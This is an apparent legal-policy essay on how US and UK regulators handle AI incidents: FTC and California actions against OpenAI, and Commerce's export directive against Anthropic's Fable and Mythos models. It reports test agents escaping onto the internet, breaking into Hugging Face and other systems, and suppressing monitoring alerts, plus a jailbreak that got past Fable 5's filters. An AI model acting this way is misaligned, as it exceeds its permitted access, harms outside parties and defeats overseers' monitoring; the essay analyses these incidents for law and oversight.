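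Other companies had similar incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from tests and got into outside systems, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

### The FTC's investigation

The New York Post first reported the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency spokesperson confirmed it on September 30 but declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a senior official who called the investigation industry-wide. The agency opened it in the summer to look for unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic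 Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post that summarizes CBS and ABC reports. The FTC had not accused anyone of breaking the law.

The reports differ on the role of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names it alongside the two companies, while Bot Mutiny mentions it only as an organization from which the FTC plans to request information. The difference matters because the FTC can demand documents from a nonprofit but would have trouble charging one under Section 5, since the FTC Act generally covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or their members'.

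Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had said at a Reuters event on September 25 that this was not the time for new laws, because consumer protection and product liability law already apply to agents. He said Congress might consider other laws if those proved insufficient, but warned against listening only to the leading AI companies about regulation. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, that Ferguson also objected to describing agents as if they were people, because he thinks companies do it to avoid liability. Ferguson argued that when a tool does what its user told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

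Zweifel-Keegan presents this as a change from Ferguson's earlier caution, including his dissent in the Rytr case. But the two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers decided whether to post a false review, whereas OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Ferguson's comparison of agents with tools is imperfect, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. That could matter under civil and criminal hacking statutes, which Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee are poorly suited to agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. Section 5 has no such requirement, so the FTC could charge a company with misleading the public about its safeguards, or with carelessly running agents that cause harm, without proving that anyone meant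 to break in.

### The White House commitments

On September 29, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page safety agreement. According to Mascellino, the agreement has four parts. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

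The voluntary safety agreement that Trump and AI CEOs signed created no new legal duties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the FTC. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him comparing the agreement to "a constitution, in a way". He also said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety.

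In early December the White House published dates for the commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they came out of a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Ferguson is one of its vice chairs. The commitments remain voluntary, and some would be much easier to check than others.

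| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider tell whether a company kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Partly, because a company could rename an existing team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor, but the audit itself has no deadline |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, because the announcement is public |
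| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only with help from the auditor or an employee |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Hardly, because the company promised only to aim for a meeting |

Section 5 lets the FTC act when a company misleads consumers about whether it is keeping these commitments, but it does not turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Zweifel-Keegan's statement that the FTC can enforce the commitments is true only in this limited sense.

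### From a broken promise to a deception charge

To charge a company with deception over its safety promises, the FTC would have to establish several things.

1. The company made a claim to consumers. A signature on an agreement with the president is a weak example, since consumers were not the intended audience. A statement on the company's website or in its sales material is a much better one.
2. The claim was false or misleading. If the company said that it tests models in isolated environments, the FTC can compare the statement with what the company was doing at the time. A promise about the future is harder, because plans can honestly change. The FTC would need evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise, or went on advertising it after dropping it.
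3. A reasonable consumer would probably have been misled. A slogan such as "we take safety seriously" is too vague to be proved false. A claim that staff monitor every test is specific enough.
4. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect a consumer's choices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency presumes this for express claims. A company could still dispute it.

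OpenAI could reasonably contest materiality, since people who use ChatGPT for recipes probably do not choose it because of how OpenAI tests unreleased models. But a hospital that gives OpenAI confidential files is more likely to care whether the company can control its own agents, and the FTC also treats small businesses and other organizations as consumers.

Suppose a company that signed the agreement hires no auditor, but its website says in February 2027 that an independent auditor is checking its safety controls. The FTC could easily charge it with deception, because the statement is specific and false. If the company instead announces in January that it won't hire an auditor, the FTC has a much weaker case. The company has still broken its word to the president, but customers who read the announcement know the truth. A competitor that never promised an audit can skip one without deceiving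 anybody. This makes deception law a poor way to raise safety standards, because the companies that promise most take the greatest legal risk.

The FTC could also charge unfairness, as it did with Rite Aid. That charge would not depend on a promise, so it would fit the attack better, since Hugging Face and its users had not relied on anything OpenAI told its own customers. The agency would have to show that careless testing caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers who could not avoid it. Substantial injury would be the hard part to prove if the only known harm to consumers was access to five datasets, though the FTC could cite later incidents as evidence that worse harm was likely.

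### What the FTC could order, and why there would be no fine

If the investigation finds a violation, the most likely outcome is a settlement. OpenAI might agree not to misrepresent its safety practices, a promise similar to the one OkCupid made about personal data. The FTC could also use its fencing-in power to seek outside inspections of test environments and prompt reports of every escape. After *LabMD*, its lawyers would have good reason to define those duties precisely. An order requiring OpenAI to disconnect test machines from the internet would be easier to enforce than one requiring "reasonable" isolation.

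The FTC could also ask a company to delete a model that keeps escaping, by the same reasoning as a product recall. However, no court has confirmed that the FTC has this power, and the agency has lately been reluctant to use it.

A fine would be unlikely for a first violation. Section 5 does not itself provide for one, and the FTC probably could not seek one by other means, because it has no rule on testing AI agents and has never litigated a case about such agents. ABC's report that the investigation could end in civil penalties is therefore correct only if the FTC finds a violation of a more specific law.

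A company that misled customers throughout 2027 and accepted an order in early 2028 would owe a penalty only if it repeated the false claim after that.

To get refunds, the FTC would have to meet the dishonesty standard in Section 19. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the attack. Such evidence would help the FTC meet the standard if it showed that the people responsible for OpenAI's public claims about safety knew the claims were wrong. The agency would still have to estimate how much of the price of a ChatGPT subscription was for safe testing, which could be close to nothing.

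Because ChatGPT subscriptions renew automatically, the FTC could try the broad reading of ROSCA, the subscription law, and seek penalties even for a first violation. But a claim about how a company tests unreleased models is further from the terms of the subscription than a claim about what the chatbot can do.

The FTC would have struggled to put a dollar amount on this kind of deception even before 2021, so the recent court rulings did not cause the lack of a fine.

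### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, the day the FTC confirmed its investigation. On November 16, he sued OpenAI's operating company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The FTC might not be able to charge the foundation.

The first claim in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. OpenAI also admitted to the state that it had lost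 control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

These allegations would fit a Section 5 deception case with almost no changes. The gap between 80 and 27 is less damaging than it looks, because failing to disclose an incident is deceptive only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. A specific assurance about monitoring that was false when OpenAI published it would be stronger evidence for Bonta.

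Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the whole community shares. Nuisance law traditionally deals with problems such as polluted water and blocked roads. One advantage here is that the state can ask a judge to end a continuing danger without showing that anyone relied on OpenAI's promises. But Bonta has to persuade the judge that the danger is continuing. He points to later intrusions, including one into a foreign government's health database, and to OpenAI's own report in October that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts.

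OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state had singled OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Given the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, that is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is not a defense to a claim that OpenAI misled its customers. Pusateri also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office during the investigation, while Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

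Bonta seeks ordinary remedies: court orders ending the alleged violations and removing the nuisance, restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the violations, and civil penalties. He can seek all of these without an earlier order against OpenAI. The table's Florida column covers a separate June 2026 suit over ChatGPT's effects on its users, described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

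| | FTC, first violation of Section 5 | California's suit | Florida's suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | None | $2,500 per violation, from each defendant | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Money for victims | Only through Section 19 | Restitution | Damages |
| Profits | Not provided for in Section 13(b) or Section 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Order to change conduct | Yes | Yes, including removal of the nuisance | Yes |

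The size of California's penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. The two defendants together would owe at most $200,000 if the judge counted one violation for each of 40 misleading statements, or $5 billion if the judge counted one for each of a million California customers who saw such a statement. Judges can also set a lower amount per violation, so neither figure is a prediction. But the possibility of a very large penalty gives the state bargaining power that the FTC lacks at this stage.

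California's penalties are also safer from the constitutional challenge that stopped the SEC's in-house fines. The state has to sue in court, and the Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury does not apply to state courts. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020) that the state constitution does not require a jury in these penalty cases either, so a judge can decide them.

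At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of states was investigating the company, which said it was cooperating. Cooley's lawyers predicted after *AMG* that the FTC would work more with states that could still win refunds. Nothing suggests that the FTC asked for the California case, so the case is not evidence of such cooperation. But it does show that a state may have an ordinary remedy that a federal agency lacks, which reduces the pressure to invent an unusual one.

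### The FTC's warning about state laws

States may also regulate how AI models behave, but the FTC has suggested that obeying such laws could violate federal law. In December 2025, Trump ordered the agency to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

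The FTC argues that because companies advertise chatbots as helpful, customers expect the most accurate answers the system can give. Customers cannot tell when a developer has steered an answer toward some other goal, so undisclosed steering misleads them. A developer could still steer answers and avoid liability by disclosing, clearly and conspicuously, that its system puts other objectives ahead of accuracy. The agency has already acted against a company that exaggerated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text.

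Critics think the proposal exceeds the FTC's authority. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the FTC did not identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its chatbot says, as it protects video game makers and newspaper editors. In 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because its chair thought the government should not judge the content of news. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly urges the FTC to withdraw the proposal because the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

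The constitutional objection is strongest for chatbots that discuss politics or religion. Fentonmiller's example is Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that discloses its religious outlook but also promises the truth, and could therefore face a charge for giving Catholic answers. The objection is weaker for a tool that predicts something measurable, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, because a seller has no right to lie about its error rate. For such tools, the FTC's theory has a different weakness, because "helpful" is a much vaguer claim than the ones in its earlier cases. A judge would ask whether a reasonable customer takes it to mean "as accurate as possible". A policy statement cannot settle that question, because it does not bind courts, and since *Loper Bright* they do not have to defer to the agency's reading of the law.

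The proposal would also do less to override state laws than the warning implies. Suppose a company sells software that predicts which job applicants will stay for two years. The software is right 72 percent of the time, partly because it marks down people with career gaps, most of whom are women. To comply with a state law against discrimination, the company stops using career gaps, and accuracy falls to 71 percent. Under the FTC's theory, the company would deceive employers if it kept advertising the old accuracy or hid the change. If it tells them about the change, it complies with both laws, so a court would have little reason to find that the federal law overrides the state law.

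A company that made the change without disclosing it would risk an FTC order, but normally no fine for a first violation. Ignoring the state's law could lead to a penalty right away if the state has powers like California's. If the company believed it could obey only one of the two governments, it would usually save money by obeying the state.

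## The Fable and Mythos directive: export controls used to stop a model

To make a company withdraw an AI model, the FTC would have to win a case or negotiate a settlement. The Commerce Department did it by letter on June 12, 2026, when it used a 2018 export law to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The company turned both off for every customer that night. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

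### The 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company kept from general use because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Perez explains that only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anyone who jailbroke Fable 5, meaning they got past its filters, could use some of the abilities Anthropic meant to withhold.

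Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and computing supplier, found a way to do this, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Accounts differ on what officials had told Anthropic by then. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. An administration official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds when they learned of the jailbreak.

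Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The letter said the company needed a license before transferring Fable or Mythos "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, so the requirement covered visa holders in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign.

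Those who lost access included people with no plausible connection to the threat. The UK's AI Security Institute was cut off while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Few businesses that had built products on Fable 5 had planned for this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that their contingency plans covered a supplier's failure, and Anthropic had not failed.

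On June 26, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

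By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, and that the terms of the commitments are still undisclosed. An FTC consent order, by contrast, sets out a company's duties in public.

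### How an export law can reach a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it through regulations. BIS normally puts an item on a public list, and companies check whether they need a license to send it to a particular country.

The act also lets the department tell a single company that it needs a license, as the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* sets out. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, is confidential, takes effect immediately and requires no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often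 before publishing a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic was broader than those, covering every foreigner in the world.

The regulations also treat a company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, if a company gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer working in San Francisco on a visa, the law treats this as an export to India. A letter about exports could therefore restrict people who never left the United States.

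### What the letter cited

Early commentators had to guess at the directive's legal basis. Just Security wrote that the government had disclosed neither the order nor its legal authority, and Perez's article still described the directive as unpublished in October. The department does not appear to have published it, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg printed the letter on June 16. The letter cites section 744.22, a regulation about military intelligence, and a part of the 2018 act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

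Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he cited a risk of the models reaching foreign military intelligence. The reports are compatible because Lutnick named a risk in the letter but offered no facts to show that it was real.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Customers use Fable 5 over the internet, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be controlling, some of which fit the export rules much better than others.

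| What the government might control | Who receives it | Fit with the export rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic employees who work with them | Good, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Customers who obtain them | Arguable, because information needed to develop or use a controlled item counts as technology |
| Any use of the running model | Every customer | Doubtful, because BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

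The letter restricted all use, which is the hardest of the three to defend. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls. This suggests lawmakers thought the law did not already cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes spells out a power that an agency already has.

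The Harvard essay adds that a customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" if it does not reveal the technology. The essay concludes that if using Fable is not a release, the department had no authority to keep Fable from foreigners inside the United States.

The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the ability without the weights, and Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese companies do this to its models. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to the way skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code, which programmers write, from object code, the translated version a computer runs. The regulations do not count giving object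 code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though this reconstruction is possible. The comparison helps customers inside the country more than those abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports.

Controlling outputs would avoid the argument over release, since a customer clearly receives the answer. But the letter named the models, not their outputs, and did not identify the controlled items that the outputs would help someone build. Most outputs are harmless. If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to shorten a lease, the answer is not weapons technology under any reading of the regulations. Rozenshtein reasons that a ban on all foreign use would have to be a precaution, justified only if Anthropic's filters could not separate harmless answers like this one from attack code.

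The order therefore had its strongest legal basis where it applied to foreign employees who handle the weights. It may also have done the most practical harm there because, as Rozenshtein warned, some of those employees were the researchers who could fix the jailbreak.

### Whether the cited provisions fit

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence agencies and their work in a limited set of countries. The text on the BIS website lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries. The bureau can tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such users. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for this concern, but they found no precedent for using the provision to require a license for every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

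The department could defend the wider ban by arguing that an intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name. That is a reasonable concern about a service sold online, but it applies equally to an officer who claims to be American, and the letter did not require Anthropic to check the identity of Americans.

The 2018 act tells the government to identify emerging technologies through a process that includes public comment. It then directs the Commerce Department to control "technology identified pursuant to" that process, which may include interim controls such as informing a company that it needs a license, according to the text on FindLaw. On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether he had followed the process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

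Lutnick could argue that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if they had to wait for public comment. His critics could reply that the act allows interim controls only for technology the government has already identified. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, so no past practice supports either reading.

Neither provision exempts a model because it is already on sale, but another regulation might. That regulation excludes software that a company has widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay calls it a "plausible out" for Anthropic. This argument is in tension with the company's best point on release, because it is hard to say that Anthropic has disseminated a model to customers who never receive it.

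Other legal options would not have helped the government much more. The Treasury Department uses an emergency-powers act to impose sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But that act forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers, and according to the Harvard essay it is an even weaker basis than the export law. BIS might have put models on its public list, where the Biden administration had created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Even that category would not have applied to customers, who never get the weights.

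### What evidence was required

The regulation requires an "unacceptable risk" but doesn't specify how much proof is needed. The government's public case came largely from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable, and that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, the government sent the letter only after Anthropic refused.

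Anthropic disputed almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because no safeguard in the industry is perfect.

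Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces the disagreement to two ideas of risk. Under the first, the government should restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Under the second, a dangerous ability is reason enough, even if many other models have it. The first idea makes restrictions rare, but an agency needs to know what every other model can currently do to apply it, and may not. The second is easier to apply and could cover nearly every advanced model. The best argument for it is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

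Judged by the first idea, the evidence on this jailbreak favors Anthropic. The company found in its tests that the older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce Amazon's results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who had less at stake in Fable 5 than Anthropic did, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government then lifted them once Anthropic had a filter for that one technique, which suggests it did not fear the model's abilities in general. Still, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it conceded that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually.

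Officials may have had a reason they did not disclose. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Such access would fit the military-intelligence provision far better than the jailbreak does, but Anthropic says the government never raised it.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not tell a House hearing in July whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House about the models. He insisted that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office elsewhere in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter, as they do license applications. So the department may have had sound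 evidence, but few people outside it could check.

### Why no court decided the question

A company that objects to an agency's decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside decisions that are arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. But the department's work under the 2018 export act is, with narrow exceptions, exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on public comment and court review, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024).

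The exemption also makes *Loper Bright* less useful to a challenger, because the Court based that ruling on a statutory section that does not apply here. A judge might well interpret the export law independently anyway.

Courts can usually still hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded a statute. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on the second ground on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it called the harm to its business "existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarizes its claim that the directive exceeded both the export law and the emergency-powers act. The opinions on remote access would have helped Legion, but such claims are hard to win because the challenger generally has to show a clear overreach, not just a better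 reading of the law.

The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the judge with no restriction to lift. Legion could argue that the dispute is not over because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but it would have to persuade the court that he was likely to do so.

Anthropic had the strongest interest in a ruling but did not join the suit. It had filed confidentially for an initial public offering only weeks before, and it complied and negotiated. Defying the directive was also much riskier than refusing to pay an FCC fine. After *AT&T*, a phone company can refuse to pay, wait for the government to sue, and ask for a jury. An export license requirement takes effect immediately, and a company that ignores it to test the law may face prosecution.

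Anthropic did go to court over a different order. In February and March 2026, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The government had to submit the record behind that decision, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in the opening paragraph of its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "The record is slim." Although a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports, court review made the government give its reasons. Nobody made the Commerce Department do that for Fable and Mythos.

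### An executive order against licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, says that nothing in the section on new models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Commerce Department then imposed a license requirement on two new models.

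The contradiction is more about policy than law. The disclaimer says only that the order itself creates no licensing power, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing authority. Another clause bars anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so Anthropic could not have sued over a breach.

Anthropic could not have used the new review process for Fable 5 either. The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the process and decide which models it would cover, and Anthropic released Fable 5 seven days after the order. The company had given the government access under an earlier agreement. According to S&P Global, Kessler nonetheless described the order as the current framework at the July hearing and warned that his bureau could restrict the models of developers who ignored it. That warning gives developers good reason to treat the voluntary process as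 compulsory.

### A power Congress never granted

The Commerce Department used an export law for the June 12 letter because it was the closest available law that allowed it to act within hours. Congress had never given any agency the power to stop a dangerous AI model, so the court rulings since 2021 had not removed one, and the substitution claim does not explain the letter.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* similarly argues that without a legislative framework, the government can control AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions". A law written for dangerous models would presumably have let an official suspend Fable 5 for everyone, or only its answers about cybersecurity, depending on the evidence. An export law could only restrict access by nationality, which had little to do with the jailbreak, and Anthropic had no means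 of sorting users that way.

The two sides disagreed less about whether such a power should exist. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. On June 12, the company complained that the government had used no "statutory process". Rozenshtein concludes that Congress has to create one if the government wants to switch models on and off, and members have since introduced bills to do so.

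Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls are the right starting point. They argue that the United States cannot stop advanced AI from spreading abroad but can regulate it better at home. A domestic law would also have let the department avoid the dispute over whether typing a question is an export.

### A request without an order

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the administration had asked it to. OpenAI had given the partners' names to the government. It called the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for releases. Perez writes that the company complied under protest and that the request rested on voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI signed in 2024. The Guardian reported the model's general release on July 9.

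OpenAI's delay lasted about two weeks, nearly as long as Anthropic's shutdown, but the government sent no letter, cited no statute and threatened no penalty. Customers also had nothing to challenge in court. OpenAI probably agreed to the request because it had just seen what happened to a competitor that, by the government's account, had refused one.

The evidence is mixed on whether the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with the company, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other developers. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, which suggests that they were at least partly worried about hacking abilities. That does not explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a threat of prosecution, unless Anthropic had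 in fact turned down a request.

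## Clearview AI, the EU AI Act and US bills: powers written into law

The Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to stop Fable 5 because Congress had never let anyone order a company to withdraw an AI model. European laws explicitly let data-protection regulators fine a company for a first violation and make it erase data, and the EU AI Act lets authorities take AI systems off the market. European regulators have still had trouble enforcing fines. Clearview AI has been fighting a British fine since 2022, and an Italian court annulled a fine on OpenAI without considering whether the company had broken the law. This suggests that unclear statutes may not be the main weakness in the American cases.

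### Clearview AI and the reach of British law

Clearview, an American company, collects photos of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of the collection. A police officer uploads a picture, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. On May 23, 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, fined the company £7,552,800. It also ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete the data it already held on them. The ICO (2022) found that Clearview had gathered more than 20 billion images without a lawful reason and without telling the people in them.

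Unlike the FTC, the ICO did not need an earlier order or a specific rule to impose the fine. It still ordered deletion, which counts against the substitution claim, although the order covered data and not models.

Clearview, which by then served only customers outside the UK, replied that British law did not apply to it. The UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the UK. But it excludes activities that fell outside the EU law it came from. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, held that Clearview's work related to monitoring but that the exclusion applied, because its customers were foreign police and security agencies. The ICO therefore "lacked jurisdiction" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test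 of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

The ICO appealed and won in October 2025. According to the summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the exclusion covers only activities that EU countries have reserved for themselves, so a private company does not escape the law by working for the police. The judges also held that monitoring does not require a person to watch anyone. Software that collects and sorts images for later use may be enough.

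Clearview appealed in turn, and the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days from October 19, 2026. Rijo's account of the dispute relies on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO. On that account, Clearview loses if the court finds that the company itself monitors people. If only its customers do, the court must decide whether Clearview's work is closely enough related to that monitoring and whether serving foreign states exempts it. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

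Even if the ICO won, the First-tier Tribunal would still have to hear Clearview's appeal against the fine and the order themselves, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Four and a half years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law. Under British law, a company generally does not have to obey an enforcement notice while it appeals.

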